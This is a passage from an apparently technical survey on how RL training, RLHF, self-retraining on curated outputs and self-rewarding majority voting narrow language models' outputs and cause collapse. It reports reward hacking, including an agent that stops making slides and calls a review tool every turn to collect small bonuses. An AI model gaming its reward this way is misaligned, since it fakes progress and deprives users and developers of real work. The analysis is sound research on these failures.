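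Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve almost any problem. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, and they base their claim on realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. By that standard, a model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it half the time has learned nothing new, though most users would say it had learned to solve the problem.

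The two sets of results are compatible. Ordinary RLVR runs on familiar maths and coding problems often reduce the range of problems a model can solve, while longer runs on more varied tasks can extend it. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model. *ProRL* kept its checking rules fixed throughout, so a fixed reward does not by itself limit a model to what it could already do. However, *ProRL* also replaced the reference model during the run, which changed the objective.

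### Variety among correct answers

Pass@k says little about variety, because a model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100 per cent. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark, ModeBench, whose checking program reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. The tasks include colouring the points of a graph, writing Python code and choosing ingredients under constraints. If q_c is the share of a model's correct answers that use solution c, their diversity score is

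1 − Σ q_c²,

the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. A model that always uses one solution scores 0, and an even split between two scores 0.5.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on five kinds of task, and the diversity score fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. Accuracy generally held steady or improved.

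Large commercial models also concentrate their outputs on a few answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 128 graph problems at one level correctly in eight attempts each, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Extra attempts added little variety. On Python problems with hundreds of valid outputs, 512 attempts produced between one and four of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of these models to test, so they could not tell which stage of training caused the concentration.

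Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated how a policy can lose one of its correct solutions. The policy had two groups of correct answers with equal rewards and learned from 8, 16 or 32 samples at a time. When the groups started with equal probability, random sampling made their probabilities diverge, usually faster with fewer samples. In 92 per cent of a larger set of 900 runs, some of which began with unequal probabilities, one group fell below an average of one sample per step. Only 2.6 per cent of those groups recovered within the next 200 steps. These runs included a KL penalty, with β at 0.01 or 0.05.

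The language models' answers became less varied after GRPO, even though pass@8 did not fall. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the proportion of distinct equations across eight answers fell from 0.48 to 0.40, and a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.076 to 0.055.

Both groups of researchers reduced the loss of variety without changing the reward, by storing correct answers and continuing to train on them. d'Aliberti and colleagues keep one example of every solution the model has found and train on each equally often. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, their main method achieved 90 per cent higher pass@8 than the GRPO variant alone and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. When they later changed a task, for instance by removing an ingredient, the model's more varied answers were more likely to include one that still worked. The method can only preserve solutions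 that the model has already found.

### Variety after RLHF

RLHF tends more strongly to concentrate outputs, because reward models rarely give two outputs the same score. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured the effect in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, first published in 2023. They tested models on summarising and following instructions, comparing those that had only imitated human-written examples with those that had also gone through RLHF. The RLHF models did better on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to any one input were much less varied.

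*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" from Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training. The paper's figures imply that the model named about 18 different shades. After training with an added reward for differing from other good answers, it named 40. The experiment shows how narrow the model's range was and that further training could widen it, but it doesn't show what had narrowed it, because there was no comparison with Qwen3-8B before alignment.

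### How a fixed reward model goes wrong

A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so it scores some outputs too highly. Those outputs may be very rare at first, but training makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not the scores are accurate. This moves the policy towards the outputs that the reward model overrates most.

Suppose a model gives poor answers half the time and good ones almost half the time. Once in 10,000 times, it gives a useless answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2. The formula for the penalised optimum gives the following results:

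| KL strength β | Average score | Good answers | Exploiting answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.50 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 73% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 96% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

Weakening the penalty improves the model at first and then ruins it, but the average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the damage.

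Ordinary noise in the reward doesn't necessarily have this effect. If an output's true quality and the reward model's error are independent and both normally distributed, average quality rises under the same formula by the variance of quality divided by β, so it keeps rising as the penalty weakens. Training goes wrong in the example because a rare output has an unusually large error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in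 gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and then declines, even as the smaller model's score continues to rise. Larger reward models and more comparison data raised the achievable gold score. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early: it kept the policy from going as far, but did not give a better gold score at the same distance.

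*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the turning point geometrically. Each policy is a point in a region with flat walls, and each reward is a direction in the same space. At first the policy can move in the direction of the measured reward, and the true reward also rises if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to move along the wall instead, and the true reward may then fall.

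For example, suppose a reward model's score is accuracy plus length, while the true reward, the value to readers, is accuracy minus half of length. If accuracy and length both rise by 0.1, the score rises by 0.2 and the true reward by 0.05. Once accuracy reaches its maximum, only length can still rise, and each further 0.1 of length raises the score by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.05. The paper derives a rule for stopping before the true reward falls. Using it requires a limit on how far apart the directions of the two rewards can be, which a developer may not have if the reward model is wrong in unknown ways.

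Collapse under a flawed reward can also take other forms. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tried to make Qwen3-1.7B reason more briefly by adding a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. The untrained model scored 88.8 per cent on MATH-500 and used about 5,550 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer. One run with the bonus ended at 84.4 per cent with 2,255 tokens. A second run, with a different random seed, ended at 59.6 per cent with 591 tokens. Three more runs, in which the reward also depended on the length of wrong answers, all collapsed to between 61.8 and 66.2 per cent.

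The extra term seemed to do damage even at a weight of 0.01. This is less surprising given how GRPO scales rewards. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight, so 0.01 has the same effect as 0.1. Still, one of the two runs without the extra term also collapsed, so the five runs are weak evidence that the term caused the damage.

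The model clearly lost quality under GRPO, and it did worse even on the reward it was training on. At 59.6 per cent accuracy, the trained model could average a reward of at most 0.77 on these test problems, excluding the reward for correct formatting, while the untrained model averaged at least 0.89.

### The slide-making agent

In a clearer case of exploitation, an agent stopped doing its job. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to research a topic and make slides for a business presentation. The agent had 14 tools, including a web search, a slide generator and `review_deck`, which reported on the current slides without changing them. The quality score, from 0 to 1, combined automatic checks of structure and content, another model's judgement of the design, and a measure of how well a model could reconstruct the original request from the slides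 alone.

At each step, the agent's reward was the change in the quality score plus a small amount for the action: 0.01 for a successful tool call, −0.02 for a failed one, and 0.1 for successfully finishing the presentation. The training reward also subtracted 1 point for a failed call and 2 points for unreadable output. The developers used GRPO with two samples per prompt and no KL penalty.

Training improved the agent at first. After 200 steps, its average quality was 0.724, compared with 0.544 for the untrained model, and it completed 46 of 48 test presentations. By step 300 it completed none. It took two useful actions and then called `review_deck` for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000 it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides. Its quality score was zero, but it received 0.35 in reward because each call earned 0.01.

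Meanwhile, the training reward had kept improving, averaging −0.95 over the first 50 steps, −0.66 just before step 200, and about −0.1 after step 400. Kumar and Arunachalam had taken the wide spread of rewards around step 300 as a sign of healthy variety. When they tested the agent, they found that the spread came from remnants of the untrained model's behaviour, and that the best-scoring samples were successful reviews. The agent had lost variety and quality because it had settled on one action that produced nothing.

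Under the step-by-step reward, making a presentation would have earned more than reviewing forever. Changes in quality add up to the final quality, so a presentation of average quality was worth about 0.82 with the finishing bonus, more than twice what the reviews earned. But `review_deck` always reported success, even when there were no slides, while making slides risked a penalty. Kumar and Arunachalam call constant reviewing a local optimum, meaning that small departures from it lowered the reward even though a very different policy would have earned more.

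They attribute the collapse to the unconditional bonus, the missing KL penalty and the use of only two samples. With two samples, GRPO gives the better one a weight of +1 and the worse one −1 however small the difference, so a harmless review is reinforced as strongly when the alternative is slightly worse as when it is disastrous. They conclude that longer training needs a KL penalty, but neither of their training runs had one, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty would have kept the agent making slides or only delayed the collapse.

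## Retraining on one's own selected outputs

Selection can also narrow a model from one generation to the next. Midjourney, an image generator, shows a user four pictures for each prompt, and the user enlarges a favourite. The JourneyDB dataset collects these enlarged pictures, and a developer may train the next image model on them. That model only imitates the pictures people kept, without anyone computing a reward or running reinforcement learning.

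Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove that such a loop maximises a reward anyway. In their model, generation t produces output x with probability p_t(x), and each round has three steps:

1. The model generates K outputs independently.
2. A person picks one. The chance of picking x_k is exp(r(x_k)) / Σ exp(r(x_j)), where r is a fixed reward that describes the person's taste.
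3. The developer trains the next model to imitate the picks.

Under this rule, a person choosing between two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.5 picks the higher-reward one 62 per cent of the time, which is a mild preference.

Suppose that the new model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly. Then

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) H(x), with H(x) = E[ K exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(xᵢ))) ],

where the average is over K − 1 rival outputs from the same model. An output becomes more common if H(x) is above 1. H can't exceed K, since an output that wins every time it appears becomes at most K times as common in one round.

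### Many rounds act like a weak KL penalty

With a large pool, the rivals' total stays close to its average, and H(x) becomes exp(r(x)) divided by the current average of exp(r). Each round then multiplies every output's probability by exp(r(x)) and rescales. After t rounds,

p_t(x) = p₀(x) exp(t r(x)) / Z.

The model's distribution after t rounds of selection is the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t and the first model as the reference. Ten rounds are equivalent to β = 0.1, and a hundred to β = 0.01.

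If a model starts out producing two kinds of output equally often, with rewards 0.5 apart, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better kind by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten rounds the odds are e⁵, about 148 to 1, although a person comparing the two would still pick the worse one 38 per cent of the time. The odds grow more slowly with smaller pools. After ten rounds, the exact update gives about 48 to 1 with K = 4 and about 14 to 1 with K = 2.

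### Why the improvement stops

Write w for exp(r). With large pools, the new average of w is E_t[w²] / E_t[w], which rearranges to

E_{t+1}[w] = E_t[w] + Var_t[w] / E_t[w].

The gain in each round is the variance of w divided by its average. For pools of any size, Ferbach and colleagues prove the weaker statement

E_{t+1}[w] ≥ E_t[w] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[w] / w_max,

where w_max is the highest value of w that the first model can reach. The average can never exceed w_max, so the gains must add up to a finite total. The variance therefore falls to zero, and the average rises to w_max. In the two-output example with large pools, the first round raises the average of w by 0.079 and the eleventh raises it by only 0.0017.

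The variance in this lemma is variance in reward, which is different from variety in outputs. If a thousand outputs tie for the best reward, the loop does not favor any of them. Ferbach and colleagues prove that p_t converges to the first model's distribution restricted to its best-scoring outputs and rescaled to sum to 1, so all thousand remain in their original proportions to one another. The theorem assumes that the first model gives these outputs positive total probability, that each new model imitates the selected outputs perfectly, and that sampling adds no error. Without exact ties, the limit is much narrower.

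Whether the narrowing is a fault depends on which outputs the selection excludes. Ferbach and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, starting from a model trained on its 50,000 training images. Each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser used a reward to select 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes, as the reward favoured. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward wasn't tied to any particular class, but the class shares still became steadily more unequal because classifiers are more confident about some classes than others.

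### What a fixed share of real data guarantees

Developers can mix the picks with real data. If a share α of each training set is real, with distribution p_ref, the update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) p_t(x) H(x).

The last term in the equation is never negative, so every output keeps at least α times its probability in the real data. If 10 per cent of the training data is real, a kind of image that makes up 5 per cent of the real collection will make up at least 0.5 per cent of the model's output, whichever outputs are selected.

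Ferbach and colleagues also limit how far the favourites can rise. Suppose that no output is currently more than c times as likely as in the real data. Because H is at most K, the ratio after the next round is at most α + (1 − α)Kc. Setting this equal to c gives a ceiling that holds in every round if training starts from p_ref:

c = α / (1 − K(1 − α)).

With four candidates per pick and 80 per cent real data, no output ever becomes more than four times as likely as it is in the real data. The paper states this result as a limit of log c on the KL divergence, where c is the maximum factor, here four. It also proves that the average of exp(r) stays above its value in the real data, so people's picks still improve the model. The limit exists only if α, the share of real data, is greater than (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates per pick. This is a demanding condition, requiring more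 than 75 per cent real data for four candidates and more than 95 per cent for twenty.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, show that under this condition the loop also converges to a single distribution from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to that distribution by at most K(1 − α), where distance is the largest difference in the probability of any set of outputs. Their model represents differences in people's taste by adding random noise to each person's reward. They leave convergence open for smaller shares of real data and finite pools.

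They comment that comparing more alternatives requires more reference data to keep the loop stable. Their own result for infinitely large pools casts doubt on this, because any share of real data above zero is enough there, provided that the real data gives the best outputs a positive probability and the rewards are bounded. The 75 and 95 per cent thresholds therefore probably come from the method of proof and don't mark where a loop breaks down.

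The infinite-pool case has an explicit limit:

p\*(x) = α p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α) exp(r(x))/c\*),

where c\* is the average of exp(r) at the limit. The table applies it to two kinds of output that are equally common in the real data and 0.5 apart in reward.

| Share of real data in each round | Better kind at the limit | Worse kind at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
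| 10% | 88% | 12% |
| 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 50% | 61% | 39% |

With even 1 per cent of real data in the mix, the worse kind of output becomes rare instead of disappearing. When the real share is small, the worse kind's limiting share is roughly proportional to it. That share falls much more gradually as the real data is reduced than it does under the usual KL penalty as the penalty is weakened. The formula for the limit has the same form as the optimum under the reversed penalty, KL(π₀‖π), with exp(r) in place of the reward. The resemblance makes sense because training on real examples, like the reversed penalty, penalises a model for giving them low probability.

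Real data also makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the reward. Without it, a reward error of 0.001 between two otherwise tied outputs eventually eliminates one of them. Zhao and colleagues prove that bounded reward errors have bounded effects once α is large enough for their theorems to apply.

When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with two-thirds real data, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. The run was stable even though the finite-pool theorems probably do not cover it, since keeping 2,500 images out of 50,000 suggests about twenty candidates per pick.

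### Selection by people who disagree

The pickers so far have shared one underlying taste, apart from noise. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider two groups with different fixed rewards, r₁ and r₂. Someone from the first group makes a pick with probability q, and someone from the second with probability 1 − q. With large pools,

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [ q exp(r₁(x))/E_t[exp(r₁)] + (1 − q) exp(r₂(x))/E_t[exp(r₂)] ].

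The denominators protect a minority. When the outputs that the first group likes become rare, the average of exp(r₁) falls, so each remaining liked output gets a larger boost. The first group still makes a share q of the picks, and in a large pool it can find something it likes.

Both rewards are fixed, and the whole process also has a fixed objective. The bracket is the slope, with respect to p(x), of

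F(p) = q log E_p[exp(r₁)] + (1 − q) log E_p[exp(r₂)],

and each round raises F or leaves it unchanged. With one group, F is highest when the model produces only that group's favourites. With two, the logarithms heavily penalise a model that gives either group almost nothing it likes, so the best policy can be a mixture.

Falahati and colleagues prove that the model keeps both groups' favourites under certain conditions, and that the first group's favourites have a share close to q if each group strongly dislikes what the other likes. The result depends heavily on how strong the dislike is. Suppose there are two kinds of output, each group values its own kind by Δ more than the other, and the first group makes 30 per cent of the picks (q = 0.3). Solving for the point where the update no longer changes the shares gives the first group's kind a final share of (q(1 + κ) − κ)/(1 − κ), where κ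 = exp(−Δ), or zero if that is negative.

| Gap in reward, Δ | How often a person picks their own kind from a pair | Final share of the minority's kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 24% |
| 3 | 95% | 28% |

A mild minority preference disappears completely, though the group goes on making 30 per cent of the picks.

They interpret a share of q as a fair bargain. If each group's fallback is a model that produces only the other group's favourites, a mixture with share a for the first group gives gains proportional to a for that group and 1 − a for the other. The weighted Nash product, a standard measure of a fair compromise, is then proportional to a^q (1 − a)^(1−q), which is highest at a = q. Fairness here means influence in proportion to the number of picks, so it doesn't protect a very small group.

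The theorem also assumes that no compromise output does well with both groups. Suppose output A scores 3 with the first group and 0 with the second, B scores the reverse, and C scores 2.5 with both. If the groups are equally large, an even mixture of A and B gives each group an average exp(r) of about 10.5, while C alone gives each about 12.2. The loop therefore converges to C, because both groups rate it nearly as highly as their favourite. If C scored 2 with both, the loop would converge to the mixture instead. Falahati and colleagues saw a similar change in a simulation with two clusters of points. The model kept both clusters when the groups' favourite points were more than about 2 units apart, and collapsed to the region between them when they were closer.

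Whether the minority's favourites survive also depends on the pool size, K. A rare output seldom appears twice in a small pool. If a minority of share q always picks it and the majority never does, it is selected with probability q when it appears, and its share grows only if Kq is greater than 1. A 30 per cent minority can therefore keep its favourites from disappearing with pools of four but not with pools of three. With pairs, the majority's kind always takes over in the two-kind example, however strongly the minority feels. Many preference datasets consist of paired comparisons, so the large-pool theorem may overstate how well minority favourites survive with such data.

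In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each preference favoured one image class. With a single preference, the entropy across classes ended at 0.03, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten equally common classes. It rose to 1.10 with two preferences of equal influence and to 1.69 with five. Image quality also improved. FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, fell from 100 with one preference to 78 with two and 36 with five.

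Unequal influence worked much less well. When one preference made 30 per cent of the picks and the other 70 per cent, the entropy ended at 0.04. A 30:70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the minority class had almost vanished. The idealised theory would predict this only if the groups' tastes overlapped a lot or the pools were small. At 40:60, the entropy was 0.79.

A smaller test used GPT-2, an early language model, with two target lengths as the competing preferences. The model's texts stayed more varied in length when the targets were further apart. This supports the claim about conflict, though length is a much simpler quality than those people usually disagree about.

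### Retraining without selection

A developer might instead train each model on its predecessor's outputs without selecting among them. Any loss then comes from imperfect training or from drift, the random change caused by using finite samples.

Shumailov and colleagues described this loss in 2024 and called it model collapse. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shumailov's team demonstrated it in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. Rare outputs disappear first. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely outputs, and its successor copies the frequencies in a sample of 1,000. Each output has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the sample, so the successor loses about 368 of them in one generation. The chance that two random outputs differ falls only from 0.999 to 0.998, and would take almost 700 generations to halve at that rate.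 A developer who tracked only this measure would not notice the lost outputs.

Selection removes common outputs much faster than sampling does, as the odds of 148 to 1 after ten rounds show. The sampling example also assumes that the successor only copies its sample. Real models generalise, so they can produce texts missing from their training data, but imperfect generalisation introduces its own errors.

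What the developer does with old data makes a large difference. Suppose each generation learns one number, such as the average length of a sentence, and the sampling error in each batch of data has variance σ². If every new batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance after t batches is tσ². If the developer keeps all the batches, including the original real one, batch t moves the pooled average by only 1/t of its own error. The total variance is then

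σ² (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ². After 100 batches, it is 100σ² with replacement but about 1.63σ² with accumulation, even though real data makes up only 1 per cent of the pool. Wang and colleagues credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Kazdan and colleagues (2025) with showing that accumulation prevents collapse.

Mixing in fresh real data works for a different reason, which is that it pulls the model back towards the real data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without selection, such a loop returns exponentially fast to the best model available, provided that it starts close to that model and that the best model already fits the real data well. Their proof allows a larger synthetic share when the fit is better, whereas an earlier proof by Bertrand and colleagues covered shares only up to a third. However, Wang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues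 in which even a very small amount of synthetic data caused collapse.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that models can become more alike without retraining. They gave three language models, made by Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, a shared collection of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the collection, wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects and added it to the collection. A measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5, and their last answers were nearly identical. The human posts stayed in the collection, so keeping old data did not prevent the convergence. Part of the convergence may have occurred because the models read more posts each round, from ten at the start to about a hundred by the end, and models that read larger samples of the same collection tend to see similar material.

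### The argument from outside signal

A more general argument holds that whether a self-training system improves or degenerates depends on its share of outside information. Zenil (2026) formalizes this argument in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, using α_t for the share of real data in round t. Zenil concludes that degeneration is inevitable if α_t shrinks towards zero, so the system needs a permanent supply of real data.

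Part of the argument concerns the error in the model's average, x_t, measured from the true average. Each round shrinks the old error and adds a new one, ξ_t, from sampling and imperfect training:

x_{t+1} = (1 − α_t) x_t + ξ_t.

With no real data, the model's average drifts in a random walk. If a constant share α of the data is real, the variance of that average levels off at σ²/(1 − (1 − α)²), where σ² here is the variance of each round's new error. This is about 5σ² with 10 per cent real data and about 50σ² with 1 per cent. A small permanent share of real data therefore greatly limits this drift, as Zenil argues.

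When the share of real data shrinks each round, that share alone doesn't determine whether errors stay bounded. In the later version by Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough to remove the initial error, but the calculation leaves out new errors. If each round adds an error with variance σ², the total variance under those shares is about tσ²/3 after t rounds, growing a third as fast as with no real data. Accumulating data keeps errors bounded with similar shares because each new batch has less effect on the pool than the last.

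According to Zenil's other main theorem, entropy falls in every generation of a closed loop by at least a positive amount that depends on the sample size, provided the model can overfit its sample and there is no outside correction. Entropy does fall in a model that copies its sample, but if the model has a finite list of outputs, its entropy can't keep falling at the stated rate forever because it can't go below zero. The theorem also covers imitation without selection, so it doesn't determine what happens when someone picks the training data.

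A model retrained on its own selected outputs can lose variety even when the selection adds outside information. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, all the data can be synthetic while people make every selection. Choosing one of four images can supply up to two bits of information about people's tastes. Each round adds this information, but the model's outputs still become less varied because the selections reward a single taste.

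The reference data in Ferbach and colleagues' theorems can be a stored set of the first model's outputs instead of real data. The guarantees hold for any fixed reward, including one computed by a frozen copy of the model. Such a system receives nothing from outside after the start, but every output of the first model keeps at least a share α of its original probability. The stored outputs preserve variety because they stay the same from round to round, but they can't correct the first model's mistakes, which would require new information.

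Some writers put the argument from outside signal in biological terms. Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that copying errors limit the length of genetic sequence that selection can maintain. If copying changes each symbol with probability u, and the best sequence reproduces s times as fast as its mutants, a sequence of length L survives only if s(1 − u)^L > 1. With s = 10 and one error per thousand symbols, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. By analogy, a self-training system can keep improving only while outside correction removes errors faster than training adds them. The analogy is useful for factual errors that build up over generations, but it does not supply a threshold that anyone could calculate, because a neural network has no fixed error rate per symbol and outside correction has no agreed unit of measurement. It also does not explain the narrowing in Ferbach and colleagues' loop, where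 copying is perfect.

### Whether a "ChatGPT-Zero" is possible

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with the rules of each game determining the winner. Sceptics argue that a language model can't learn the same way without human text, and call this hypothetical model "ChatGPT-Zero". They point out that gains from self-training tend to run out after two or three rounds. Once a model produces only the outputs it rates highest, few alternatives remain to select from.

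The lemma about variance supports the last step. Under a fixed reward, the gain in each round depends on how much the outputs differ in reward, and selection removes those differences. Improvement therefore levels off, but the plateau can be well above the starting point. Suppose one output in a thousand has a reward 1 higher than all the others. With large pools, its odds multiply by e each round, so it makes up half of the model's output after about seven rounds. A model that rarely finds a good answer but reliably recognises one could thus improve a great deal before it stopped. In this idealised setting, it could not produce anything to which the first model gave zero probability. This limit is a serious obstacle for a language model starting from random weights, which would almost never write a sentence worth selecting, but a much smaller one for a model that has already learned from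 human text.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that current self-improvement consistently levels off, and it treats model collapse as a separate problem from weak self-evaluation. It cites a 2023 study in which models stopped improving after revising their own text a few times, and a 2024 study in which models often failed to correct mistakes even when told where the mistakes were. Both results concern older models' ability to judge and revise their answers. They give reason to doubt that a model can be its own judge, but they don't show where a retraining loop with a reliable judge would level off.

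## Rewards computed from the model's agreement with itself

A developer who has problems but no answers can let the model supply the reward. Majority voting, introduced earlier, rewards the model's most common answer. Confidence rewards are higher for outputs to which the model assigns high probability. In self-grading, the model grades its own answer, and the grade is the reward. Some systems also have the model write the problems.

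Voting and confidence rewards change with the policy, but they reinforce what it already does most often. Suppose the reward for an output y is its log-probability, log π(y). The average reward is −H(π), so training lowers entropy. In the earlier example of a model that produces A nine times in ten and B once, the reward is −0.11 for A and −2.30 for B. This is the reverse of the entropy bonus, so training makes A even more common.

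### The push towards the current majority

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the model gives + with probability p. The developer samples three answers and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the majority vote. A + answer is in the majority unless both of the others are −, so its expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)². The expected reward for a − answer is 1 − p².

Let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be the model's logit. Under REINFORCE, a sampled + moves z by its reward times 1 − p, and a sampled − moves it by its reward times −p. The average movement, or drift, is

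F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

| Probability of + | Expected reward for + | Expected reward for − | Drift of the logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.048 |
| 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.096 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.072 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

The drift is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below, so training pushes every problem towards the answer the model already prefers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives this formula and shows that GRPO with three samples has the same drift multiplied by √2.

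If + is correct and the developer knows it, the drift is p(1 − p), which is always positive. Voting multiplies that drift by 2p − 1. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the drift is 80 per cent of what true labels would give. At 60 per cent accuracy it is only 20 per cent, and at 40 per cent accuracy the drift is as strong as at 60 per cent but toward the wrong answer.

The reward changes during training, but the objective behind it is fixed. F is the slope, with respect to z, of ½[p² + (1 − p)²], which is half the chance that two independent answers agree. Training raises agreement throughout, and the objective doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

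### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the argument to any number of answers. In one round, the developer fixes the winning answer and optimises fully under a KL penalty measured from the current policy. The formula for π\* implies that this multiplies the odds of the winning answer by exp(1/β). Their theorem states that repeated voting leads to the initial model restricted to its initial majority answer. In this process, which they call sharpening, every other answer disappears, and different lines of reasoning that end in the majority answer keep their original proportions.

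The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. The majority answer does change when each vote uses only a few answers. If p is 0.6 and the developer draws three answers, the less likely answer wins the vote 35 per cent of the time. A share that always rises could also level off below 1, but in the two-answer case it doesn't, because the drift is zero only at an even split and at certainty.

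The theorem also gives a rate of convergence, with the other answers' share shrinking by a factor of exp(1/β) per round, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Real training is unlikely to match this rate, because it applies to rounds optimised to completion, whereas actual training takes one gradient step per vote. In the two-answer model, the minority's share eventually falls only as 1/t.

He et al. tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems, using a confidence reward. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

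### Early gains, then one answer for everything

Voting can work well at first because models can often solve problems that they get wrong on a single attempt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, with 32 answers per problem and a KL penalty of β = 0.001. They used three collections of maths problems and measured accuracy on held-out competitions. At its peak, each run had roughly double the base model's accuracy. On two of the collections, voting matched the best results of training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75 per cent of the final performance of training with correct answers.

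Held-out accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the base model jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Training on the easier MATH collection ended in a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

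A model that answered 0 to every question would win every vote unanimously and earn full reward, which is how Shafayat and colleagues explain the collapse. The objective does permit a single template answer, but it also gives full reward to a model that has settled on a separate answer to each problem. That is roughly what happened in their runs on small test sets, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model became consistent on each problem, accuracy stayed high, and learning stopped because the votes no longer gave it anything to correct.

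The collapse also occurs outside mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved for a while and then converged towards a single output. In their initial comparison of Qwen and Llama models, only maths-specialised models improved under voting. Llama3.2-3B later learned from voting too, but only after they fine-tuned it on worked reasoning; fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect.

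Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which a labelled sample of 1 per cent of DAPO was enough to identify.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented the collapse for three passes through the data, even when they chose the problems by the size of the majority instead of by true accuracy.
- They had the base model vote once on every problem and stored the winning answers as permanent labels.

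The stored labels came from the model, and training used no correct answers. Training on these fixed labels was much more stable than training on live votes and reached comparable accuracy. In this comparison, updating the reward as the model changed caused the instability, which is evidence against the claim that a changing reward prevents degeneration.

### Different rewards, different failures

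He and colleagues compared five rewards of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using DAPO and tuning the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns more | How training went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
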